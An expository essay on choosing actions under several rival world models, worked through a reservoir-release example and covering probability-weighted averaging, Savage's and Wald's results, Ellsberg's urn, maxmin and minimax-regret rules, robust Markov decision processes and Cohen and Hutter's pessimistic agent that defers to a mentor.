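# Agreeing on acceptable AI actions without agreeing on a world model

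## The question: one true model, or an action every model accepts

Choosing under rival models means picking an action when several incompatible accounts of how the world works have not been ruled out. Statisticians and economists have studied the problem since around 1940, and water engineers, insurers and climate planners face it in practice. AI systems that forecast, plan and act now face it too, as do the people who oversee them. The main dispute is over how much of the disagreement anyone has to settle before acting. One answer is to find out which account is true and then take the best action under it. The other is to look for an action with tolerable results under every account and postpone the question of which is true.

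Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir above a town. A storm is two days away, and the system has three competing models of what comes next. In the first, the storm brings mild rain and an ordinary season follows. In the second, it brings enough rain to flood the town if the reservoir is already full. In the third, it brings little rain and a drought follows, so the town will later need any water released now. The system has four options. The table gives illustrative scores for each, from 0 (a disaster) to 100 (nothing to regret).

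| Action | Mild rain | Heavy rain | Drought afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 90 | 0 | 95 |
| Release a lot | 50 | 90 | 10 |
| Release some | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| Keep the standing schedule | 55 | 35 | 50 |

An action is acceptable under a model if it scores at least 40 there.

Real operators face a similar choice. In Ningbo, in eastern China, dispatching software built around an AI forecaster updates its advice on reservoir releases every five minutes. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) explains that the city may run short of water after the storm if it releases too much, but the reservoir may not have room for the flood if it releases too little. *从“经验估判”向“数据驱动”转变* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the city's system feeds a 72-hour rainfall forecast into a flood model and works out several release plans, which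 human dispatchers then compare. In the table's terms, these plans are several rows under a single column, and the problem is harder when there is more than one column.

### Models, plausible sets, acceptable actions and defaults

A *world model* is an account, explicit or learned, of how the world works and what an action would lead to. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus among AI researchers on what a world model is or what it should predict. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try actions out on them first. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.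 Prediction is the part that matters for choosing between actions. It can be written as a transition function, $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

Plenty of AI systems have no built-in simulator, and it is fair to ask whether they hold a world model at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the competent ones do, given some assumptions. Their agent works in a finite environment that it observes fully, where the transition probabilities stay fixed and every state is reachable from every other. It pursues goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. The proof offers the agent either-or choices between sub-goals. Whichever branch it goes for carries information about which is likelier to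 succeed, and enough such choices pin down an estimate of every transition probability. Write $p$ for the true probability of some transition and $\hat p$ for the estimate. The gap between them is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues show that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, because nothing useful about the transition probabilities follows from those agents' behaviour.

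The bound is weak for rare events, such as the floods a dam operator would worry about. For an agent that handles goals 51 steps deep with a 10% failure rate, the permitted error on a transition with a true probability of 1% is about 2.1 percentage points, twice the probability itself. Such an agent could be very capable day to day and still have a model in which the rare flood never happens. Two agents with equally good records could disagree about the flood's probability, and no one could tell from their records.

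The *plausible set* is the set of world models the decision-maker keeps under consideration. In the reservoir case it has three members. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, uses a similar concept, the "state space", which lists the states of the world a planner considers possible. He treats it as ultimately subjective, though data can shrink it. A crack in the dam, for example, appears in none of the table's three columns, so no method that starts from the table will guard against it.

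An *acceptable action* is one whose predicted result meets a stated minimum standard, as judged within a given world model. Water planners already use such standards. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs in which the standard is 95% reliability, meaning the chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. The analysts worked backwards from the existing system to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which it would fall below that standard. This makes the climate scientists' task easier, because they only have to distinguish "too dry" from "wet enough". But it also discards information about how much better one acceptable action is than another. Under the drought model, holding the water scores 95 and releasing some scores 45, and both are recorded as passing.

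The result also depends on where the line is set. At 50, no action in the table would pass under all three models; at 35, the standing schedule would also pass. The scores involve a judgement too, because combining objectives into one number requires deciding how much drought to accept to avoid a flood. *MARLIN* (2025), a paper on AI control of reservoir networks, keeps safety, supply, ecology and efficiency as four separate objectives because flood safety and reliable supply conflict, especially in extreme events.

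The *default* is what happens when no action wins approval: doing nothing, keeping the current plan, or asking a person. For the reservoir it is the standing schedule. Lake Mendocino in California gives good reason to doubt that defaults are neutral. In December 2012 a storm dropped almost six inches of rain on the river basin and filled the lake above its winter limit of 68,400 acre-feet. The operating manual required the operators to release the excess as soon as they safely could. Doing so lowered the lake by more than 35%, according to *Improving Reliability for Droughts & Floods*, an overview from CW3E, a weather research centre at UC San Diego. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Dettinger, Ralph and colleagues, 2021) reports that the storms then stopped for 13 months, and estimates that the operators could have saved more than 12,000 acre-feet by waiting until the next big storm appeared in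 the forecasts.

The manual made sense when it was written, because forecasts decades ago were poor and a rule based only on the water already in the lake was safer. But the rule relied on a world model in which another flood might always come soon. The manual stayed in force until October 2025, when the US Army Corps of Engineers and its partners signed a new one. The new manual lets operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet more water when forecasts indicate that this is safe. UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir* calls it the first change to the flood schedules in the dam's 66 years. The standing schedule in the table errs in the opposite direction. It scores 35 under heavy rain, so the default is unacceptable by the operators' own standard under one of the models they take seriously.

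### Where rival models turn up

Sometimes one agent holds all the rival models as hypotheses. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of a hidden budget of moves is left. After one move 63 cells are lit, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After the next, 61 are lit, and only 43 to 51 remain possible (the true figure was 50). The agent can write competing hypotheses in its notes, encode one of them as its working model, and use a move to tell them apart. Other agents run several learned world models side by side. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of Plan2Explore, which earns a reward for going where its models disagree most. Both kinds of agent treat disagreement as something to explore, which suits a game but not the storm, since nobody can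 run it twice.

Different AI systems can also have rival models. Early in October 2026, conventional forecasting models showed Hurricane Isaias heading for southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI forecaster predicted landfall on the western Florida Panhandle. The hurricane came ashore near Destin, on the Panhandle, and Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the AI forecaster had been right from the outset. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, notes that the AI forecasters also differed from one another.

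People hold rival world models, including about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon outstrips human ability, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet, make conflicting predictions about where the technology is going. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by both teams, sets out what they agree on. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to turn polarized debates about policy on artificial general intelligence towards concrete strategies.

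### Settling, weighting, or neither

Three procedures tend to blur together in discussions of this problem, and Manski's paper separates them well.

Someone can choose one model and do what is best under it. Manski calls the common version "as-if optimization", which means estimating a model and then acting as though the estimate were accurate. This doesn't require being convinced that the model is right. An operator may doubt the mild-rain forecast and still plan on it alone, in which case the doubts don't affect how the gates are set.

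Someone can also keep several models and give each a weight, usually a probability. The decision then reflects doubts about which model is right, but someone has to supply the weights.

The operator can instead list the models, look at how each action fares under each, and apply a rule that needs no probabilities. This approach has a precedent in Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which evaluates procedures that lead from data to action. Manski stresses that such a procedure need not conclude which state of the world is the true one. It still requires some beliefs, because someone has to decide which models to list and what result each action would have under them.

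Whether it is sensible to settle on one model depends largely on how often its forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Storm track forecasts can be checked within days, many times a season. By the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's forecasting model already ranked among the best, so a forecaster who had relied on it for Isaias would have had grounds to do so in advance. Forecasts of long-run hurricane risk are harder to check. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, examine 13 models that a leading risk firm uses to estimate how often hurricanes strike the US coast. Some of these models contradict each other outright. One group treats the quiet 1970s and 1980s as a phase of a natural cycle that may return. Another attributes the lull to airborne particles, mainly volcanic, that cooled the sea, and so predicts more landfalls. The standard database holds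 about 300 storms, only a third of them major, which is too little data to settle the disagreement, but insurers still have to price their policies this year.

### Deep uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, calls this predicament deep uncertainty. It exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate, the probabilities to assign to the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. In the reservoir table, the models are the columns. The table has no probabilities, which would be a row of weights above the columns. Its cells combine predictions with values, so a farmer and a homeowner on the flood plain might fill them in quite differently.

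For such conditions, RAND advises looking for "robust" policies, which hold up over a wide range of futures, rather than the policy that is optimal for the best single estimate. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds a political reason: when uncertainty is this deep, experts who lead with predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

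### What the table allows, and where the positions part

Holding the water fails under heavy rain, where it scores 0, and releasing a lot fails under drought, where it scores 10. The standing schedule also fails under heavy rain, but only by five points. Releasing some water scores 65, 60 and 45 under the three models and is the only action acceptable under all of them.

It is also the best action under none of them. An operator certain of mild rain or of drought would hold the water, and one certain of heavy rain would release a lot. So the case for releasing some depends on not being certain, and there are at least four views about what to do in that state:

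- Average over the models: give each a probability and take the action with the highest expected value.
- Guard against the worst plausible model: compare the actions by how each fares where it fares worst.
- Act only where every model agrees: take an action if it is acceptable across the whole plausible set, and otherwise fall back on the default.
- Agree on the action and leave the beliefs open: let each party accept the action for its own reasons, with no joint verdict on the models.

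People who hold these views can all choose the same gate setting and still disagree about why it is right. They differ on three points. The first is whether agreement matters when the reasons for it conflict. Someone who expects a flood likes "release some" because it makes room, while someone who expects a drought tolerates it because most of the water stays. The second is whether anyone can trust the list of models, since an action can pass under all three and fail under a fourth that nobody listed. The third is how much worse off caution can leave the operator. If the drought comes, the operator who released some is at 45, and the one who held the water is at 95.

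## The case for weighting the models and averaging

An operator who doesn't know which of the three storm models is true usually has some idea how likely each one is. Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, think the operator can act on this without ever finding out which model is right. They would have the operator weight each model by its probability and take the action that does best on the weighted average.

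Let $w_i$ be the probability of model $m_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $u(a,m_i)$ be the score of action $a$ under that model. The averaging rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u(a,m_i)$$

Suppose the operator gives mild rain a probability of 0.6, heavy rain 0.1 and drought 0.3. Holding the water then averages 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 95 = 82.5, well above the average for any other action.

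| Action | Average with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Average with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 82.5 | 55 |
| Release a lot | 42 | 58 |
| Release some | 58.5 | 59 |
| Keep the standing schedule | 51.5 | 46 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a new forecast that is six times as likely to appear if heavy rain is coming as it is under either of the other models. Using Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the weight on heavy rain by six and then rescales all three weights so that they add up to 1. The weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and releasing some water now wins by a point, so the operator changes the plan without ruling out any model.

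Many people will find the first answer alarming because it accepts a one-in-ten chance of flooding the town. Bayesians would say the fault lies in the scores. Averaging requires a scale on which the differences between scores are meaningful, and Helgeson lists such a scale, along with a unique set of probabilities, among the assumptions of orthodox decision theory. On the table's scale, a guaranteed 45 is worth as much as a coin toss between 90 and a flooded town. An operator who would prefer the guaranteed 45 should score the flood lower. If the flood scores −500, holding the water averages only 32.5 under the original weights, and releasing some becomes the best choice. So someone who averages can be as cautious as they like, provided they express that caution by changing the values rather than the probabilities.

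### Savage's axioms

It is not obvious that a sensible person must have weights at all. The classic argument that they must, or at least that they must behave as if they did, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Savage started from choices and asked what conditions a consistent chooser's preferences would meet. The economist Daniel Ellsberg would become his best-known critic, but Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), also gives a clear account of the main conditions:

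- The chooser can compare any two actions, and the comparisons are consistent. Someone who prefers holding to releasing some, and releasing some to releasing a lot, also prefers holding to releasing a lot.
- If two actions give the same result under some model, that result has no bearing on the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- The chooser rejects dominated actions. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well under every model and better under at least one.
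- The size of a prize does not affect which event the chooser would rather bet on. An operator who would sooner stake $100 on mild rain than on drought would sooner stake $10 on it too.

The argument relies mainly on the sure-thing principle. Suppose two gate settings score the same if the rain is mild, so an operator who knew it would be mild would have no reason to prefer the second. Suppose the operator also wouldn't prefer the second on learning that the rain would not be mild. Then it seems odd to prefer it without knowing whether the rain will be mild. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of choice, apart from logic itself, was so readily accepted.

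Anyone who meets these four conditions ranks events by likelihood, whether or not they think in those terms. A few further technical axioms turn the ranking into numbers. Savage proved that a person who satisfies all the conditions and axioms chooses as if they had one set of probabilities and one scale of values and followed the averaging rule. An observer could recover the probabilities from the person's bets.

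*Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, stresses that the theory is a standard for judging the results of a decision procedure, so people can act "as if" they were averaging without calculating an average. A dam operator who works from thirty years' experience could meet that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the recovered probabilities might not match what the person actually believes, though it considers a match the best explanation.

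Savage's result also doesn't guarantee that the weights are any good. An operator who gives heavy rain a probability of one in a thousand for no reason can satisfy every axiom and still flood the town.

### Wald's result: a cautious choice as a hidden belief

Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the chooser's psychology. He compared decision rules, which are procedures that turn data into actions, by their expected loss in each possible state of the world. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under certain conditions, for any rule outside the averaging class, some averaging rule does at least as well in every state. Someone looking for a good rule can therefore consider only averaging rules without missing a better one.

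The reason is geometric, at least when the list of models is finite. Each action can be drawn as a point in a space with one axis per model, where its position along each axis is its score under that model. Lotteries between actions fill the space between these points, forming a solid shape. An action that no other action or lottery dominates lies on the part of the shape's surface facing the high scores. A flat sheet can rest against the shape at that point, and the sheet's tilt gives a set of weights under which the action is best.

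In the reservoir table, no single action dominates the standing schedule. Releasing some water does better under mild and heavy rain but worse under drought, 45 against 50. A lottery between two actions does dominate it. An operator who holds the water with probability one quarter and releases some with probability three quarters can expect 71.25 under mild rain, 45 under heavy rain and 57.5 under drought, against 55, 35 and 50 for the schedule. No set of weights on the models therefore makes the schedule the best choice, though an operator might still follow it because it is the law.

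Releasing some water passes this test. If mild rain stays twice as likely as drought and heavy rain has probability $h$, holding the water averages about $91.7(1-h)$, releasing some averages $58.3(1-h)+60h$, and releasing a lot averages $36.7(1-h)+90h$. Releasing some has the highest average only if $h$ is between about 0.36 and 0.42. The operator should hold the water below that range and release a lot above it. Without the two-to-one assumption, releasing some can be best only if the probability of heavy rain is at least 0.29.

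This is awkward for an operator who puts the chance of heavy rain at 10% but releases some water "to be safe". That operator acts exactly like a colleague who thinks the chance is about 40%. Bayesians prefer the colleague's approach because the colleague has stated a number that other people can dispute. If the operator's caution comes from a horror of floods, Bayesians would want the operator to include that in the scores.

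But a cautious choice doesn't always correspond to a belief about how likely each model is. Imagine that a new levee raises the score for holding under heavy rain from 0 to 30, still below the 40 that counts as acceptable. Releasing some remains the only action acceptable under all three models. Yet a lottery with a 45% chance of holding and a 55% chance of releasing a lot now averages 68, 63 and 48.25, which beats releasing some under every model, so no weights can justify releasing some any longer. A Bayesian would take this as evidence that insisting on an acceptable result under every model can be a mistake. The cautious operator can reasonably answer that the lottery always ends in an action that is unacceptable under one of the models. People disagree about whether a lottery's average should matter to a town that will face the storm only once, and Wald's theorem doesn't settle the question.

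The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many models. With finitely many, every undominated rule is the averaging rule for some weights, as Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. One exception in the infinite case is the common practice of estimating an unknown quantity by the mean of some noisy measurements. When the noise follows a bell curve, nothing dominates this method, but no ordinary set of weights makes it best. It is only the limit of averaging rules whose weights spread ever more evenly over the possible values.

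*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that the converse can fail, because an averaging rule that gives some model no weight can itself be dominated. Suppose the operator could hold the water and also move people out of the low streets at no cost, which would raise the score under heavy rain from 0 to 20 and leave the other scores unchanged. An operator who gave heavy rain no weight would see a tie between holding with and without the evacuation, and might skip the evacuation. Giving every listed model some weight, however small, prevents this.

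### What a competent agent must know

Savage's theorem assigns beliefs to a chooser whether or not those beliefs fit the world. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign beliefs and values in this way even to an agent that acts at random, without showing what the agent had learned. Their own theorem, that general agents contain world models, assumes that the agent succeeds at long sequences of goals in a simple, fully visible world, not that it obeys axioms of rationality. The model it recovers matches that world to within a known error.

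They also tested the idea on agents that broke the assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behaviour of varying length, and reconstructed a world model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The reconstructed models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

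This result gives the Bayesian case some support that Savage's axioms cannot. An agent can keep succeeding over long horizons only if its behaviour somehow tracks the probabilities. The result shows that the agent's choices contain information about the probabilities, but not that the agent plans with a model.

The theorem doesn't show that several parties must share a world model before they can act together, because it concerns one agent in one environment. If two agents both meet its conditions in the same environment, both of their models must be close to the truth and so fairly close to each other. But for agents that handle goals 51 steps deep with a 10% failure rate, the permitted error on a transition with a true probability of 50% is about 10.5 percentage points, so their models could still be 21 points apart. The theorem also covers only agents that can succeed at a wide range of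 goals, and nobody has shown that kind of competence with a storm that comes once in decades.

Even a perfect record may not force agreement. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives a version of the theorem for partly visible worlds that also covers agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. But its goals still refer to the true state of the world. If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Two such agents could both do everything asked of them and still have incompatible accounts of what lies behind the observations.

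### Ellsberg's urn

The main objection to averaging is that the weights are often arbitrary. Forecasters can check storm-track models against outcomes all season and weight them by accuracy, but the record is too short to do this for the 13 hurricane-frequency models that the insurers use.

Even equal weights depend on how someone draws up the list of models. With a weight of one third on each reservoir model, holding the water has the highest average score, 61.7. If someone then splits the heavy-rain model into two, one where the storm arrives from the north and one where it arrives from the south, the scores and the weather stay the same. But equal weights now give heavy rain a probability of one half, and releasing a lot has the highest average, 60.

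In his best-known example, Ellsberg turns this unease into a direct challenge to Savage. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player chooses between bets on the color of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

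People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, since exactly 30 balls win under bet I and exactly 60 under bet IV. But no probabilities are consistent with both preferences, because preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black, while preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black as more likely than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same under both bets in each pair and so should make no difference.

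Ellsberg questioned people informally, not in a controlled experiment, but he let them reconsider once they had seen that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others decided to stand by their choices, including Savage himself and other people who had been committed to the axioms beforehand.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about how good their information is, as well as how likely each event seems. He used "ambiguity" for information that is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. An operator may judge mild rain more likely than drought and still be unsure how far to trust that judgement. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the experts disagree, and anyone with many rival models is in that situation.

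In a summary of the paper, Ellsberg describes people in this position as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. That sounds like the hidden belief of the operator who releases some water to be safe, except that in the urn the tilt changes from one bet to the next. The player acts as if black were rarer than red in the first pair of bets and more common than red in the second, so there is no single hidden belief to uncover.

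### The Bayesian reply

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes, however reasonable they feel, and that the problem becomes clear when people make decisions in sequence.

One of their examples concerns money already spent. In terms of Ellsberg's urn, suppose the player can first pay a small fee to make yellow a winning colour. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the player must bet on red or black. This bet is the same whether or not the player paid, since the fee can't be recovered and the ball isn't yellow. But the payment still determines the choice of a player who carries out the plan that Ellsberg's preferences recommend. They bet on red if they didn't pay, because they prefer I to II, and on black if they did, because they prefer IV to III.

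The player could instead abandon the plan and bet on red in both cases. Then the player who paid the fee ends up with bet III, despite having preferred bet IV at the start. A player who saw this coming might pay not to hear the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider an aversion to free information absurd. That seems too quick, because people sometimes have good reason to protect a plan from their own later change of mind. Still, unlike a Bayesian, someone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to accept a conflict between the plan and the later judgement.

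Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that so many sensible people choose this way because they are applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet on an urn with secret contents may well have rigged it, and a preference for known odds is good protection. The preference becomes a mistake only when nobody can manipulate the odds. On this account, an operator has no reason to fear ambiguity in the storm itself, since nobody can manipulate the weather, but might have good reason to distrust a drought forecast from a company that sells irrigation water.

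These arguments count more against Ellsberg's choices than against the complaint about arbitrary weights. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the Bayesian method leaves open what makes beliefs reasonable and how people should form them. An operator could put the chance of heavy rain at 1% or at 60% and be consistent either way.

The best practical defence of weighting the models is that the exact weights often don't matter. If mild rain is twice as likely as drought, one person who puts heavy rain at 5% and another who puts it at 30% will both hold the water. Disagreement matters when people's weights favour different actions. Suppose the operator gives mild rain, heavy rain and drought the original weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and wants to hold, while a colleague gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and wants to release a lot. Averaging gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which favours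 releasing some water, the second choice of both. They don't have to agree on which model is true, but they do have to agree on how to combine their weights. If their values differ as well, there are proofs that no method of combining can meet every reasonable condition at once.

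## The case for planning against the worst plausible model

The operator with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and the colleague with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 could choose an action without first combining their weights. For each action, they could calculate the average under the operator's weights and under the colleague's, and keep the lower figure. That figure is 27.5 for holding the water, 42 for releasing a lot, 40.5 for the standing schedule and 58.5 for releasing some. Releasing some water has the highest figure, so they can choose it without either of them changing their mind about the storm.

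Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this approach its standard form. Let $C$ be the set of weightings that the decision-maker takes seriously. The worst-case rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

$$W(a)=\min_{w\in C}\sum_i w_i\,u(a,m_i)$$

If $C$ contains a single weighting, this is the averaging rule. If $C$ contains every possible weighting, an action's minimum comes from putting all the weight on its least favourable model, so the rule compares the lowest score in each row of the table. These scores are 0 for holding the water, 10 for releasing a lot, 45 for releasing some and 35 for the standing schedule, so the rule picks releasing some.

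Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the operator still thinks mild rain is twice as likely as drought, but can say only that the chance of heavy rain is at least 5% and below some upper limit. The worst-case rule favours holding the water if that limit is under about 36%, and releasing some if it is higher. This helps defend the operator who put heavy rain at 10% and released some water "to be safe", whom Bayesians accused of acting on a hidden belief of about 40%. The worst-case rule supports that release if the operator merely can't rule out a 40% chance.

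### The axioms behind the rule

Savage derived the averaging rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule the same way. They kept the requirements that comparisons be consistent and that nobody prefer an action that does worse in every state of the world, but they changed the condition on how preferences behave when two actions are mixed by lottery.

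Under the usual condition, called independence, someone who prefers one action to another still prefers it after mixing both with the same third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state. They add a condition called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either.

The reason is hedging. If an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, a bet on red and a bet on black seem equally good. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer it to either bet. Under the averaging rule, the coin toss can never be worth more than the better of the two bets.

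Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who meet all the conditions choose as if they followed the worst-case rule, using one scale of values and a set of probability weightings. The rule also produces Ellsberg's choices. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow, the worst-case averages are about $33 for bet I, $0 for bet II, $33 for bet III and $67 for bet IV. Someone following the rule therefore picks I over II and IV over III, a pair of choices that no single probability weighting could justify.

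Wald, whose theorem strongly supports averaging, also thought it reasonable to guard against the worst case when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms imply his criterion, but they don't determine how large the set of priors should be, just as Savage's axioms don't determine the weights.

### Minimax regret

An operator who released some water and then has to explain the decision to a town in drought may care less about the score of 45 than about the 50 points that holding would have added. The regret of an action under a model is how far it falls short of the best action under that model, and the minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest:

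$$\min_a\ \max_i\ \Big[\max_b u(b,m_i)-u(a,m_i)\Big]$$

Gilboa and Schmeidler credit this rule to Savage as well, and are careful to separate it from their own. In the reservoir table the best scores are 90 under mild rain, 90 under heavy rain and 95 under drought, which gives these regrets:

| Action | Mild rain | Heavy rain | Drought afterwards | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
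| Release a lot | 40 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Release some | 25 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the standing schedule | 35 | 55 | 45 | 55 |

Releasing some water wins again, with a largest regret of 50. But the two rules won't always agree. Suppose we add a fourth model in which an earthquake breaks the dam, and releasing a lot scores 5, releasing some 3, following the schedule 2 and holding 0. The worst-case rule now picks releasing a lot, because its lowest score is 5 and every other action's is lower. The fourth model determines that choice even though every action scores badly under it. The regret rule still picks releasing some, because no action's regret under the fourth model can exceed 5.

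Regret has a different weakness because it depends on what else the operator could have done. With three models again, if a jammed gate makes it impossible to release a lot, the best available score under heavy rain drops to 60. The standing schedule's largest regret falls to 45 while the figure for releasing some stays at 50, so the rule switches to the schedule even though neither action has changed. The schedule is also unacceptable under heavy rain, where it scores 35.

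An operator who leaves the final decision to someone else might want a shortlist of actions rather than just one. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) develops regret rules for choosing such a shortlist. The rules cap the number of actions on it and use sets of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Sequences of actions

Dam operators set the gates many times in one storm, and each setting affects the next. The usual tool for such problems is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy tells the agent what to do in every situation. The robust version replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a whole family $\mathcal P$, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

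$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

An agent can plan for the worst plausible model and still learn from evidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two models. An agent keeps returning to the same starting point, where one action always leads to a reward and the other never does. Which action is rewarded depends on the model. An agent that never learns can guarantee only half the rewards on average, by tossing a coin every time. An agent that tosses the coin once, sees what happens and then sticks to the right action does better under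 both models.

When the family $\mathcal P$ can have any shape, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that researchers have therefore concentrated on rectangular families. In the simplest kind, an imaginary adversary picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This makes the calculation manageable, but it also lets the adversary mix the models. In Grand-Clément's example, the adversary could make both actions fail, which happens in neither model, and every policy would be worth nothing. At the reservoir, it could send a flood if the operator holds the water and a drought if the operator releases it. Rectangular planning can therefore be much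 more cautious than the original models justify.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

A robust planner starts with a family of models that someone else has supplied. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized AI agent that instead forms its own set of plausible models as it learns. Their motive was safety, because designers can't define every bad outcome in a complex environment and so can't program an agent to avoid them all.

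At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights on its world models by Bayes' rule, using everything it has observed so far.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which the designers choose.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward under any of the models it kept. It selects the policy for which this minimum is highest. That minimum is the policy's pessimistic value.
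4. It decides whether to let a mentor act instead. The mentor is a person, or a policy that people already know to be safe. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero.

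If $\mathcal M_t^\beta$ is the set of models kept at time $t$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, the third step selects

$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

If we ignore the mentor, the agent's choice in the reservoir example depends heavily on $\beta$. With weights of 0.6 on mild rain, 0.3 on drought and 0.1 on heavy rain, a $\beta$ of 0.85 keeps only mild rain and drought, so the agent holds the water. A $\beta$ of 0.95 also includes heavy rain, so the agent releases some. The weights only determine which models are included. Once heavy rain is included, it counts as much as the other two models despite its lower weight.

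Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, this agent's pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also proved that, for any event $E$ in a broad class, designers can choose $\beta$ so that the agent will probably never be the first to make $E$ happen.

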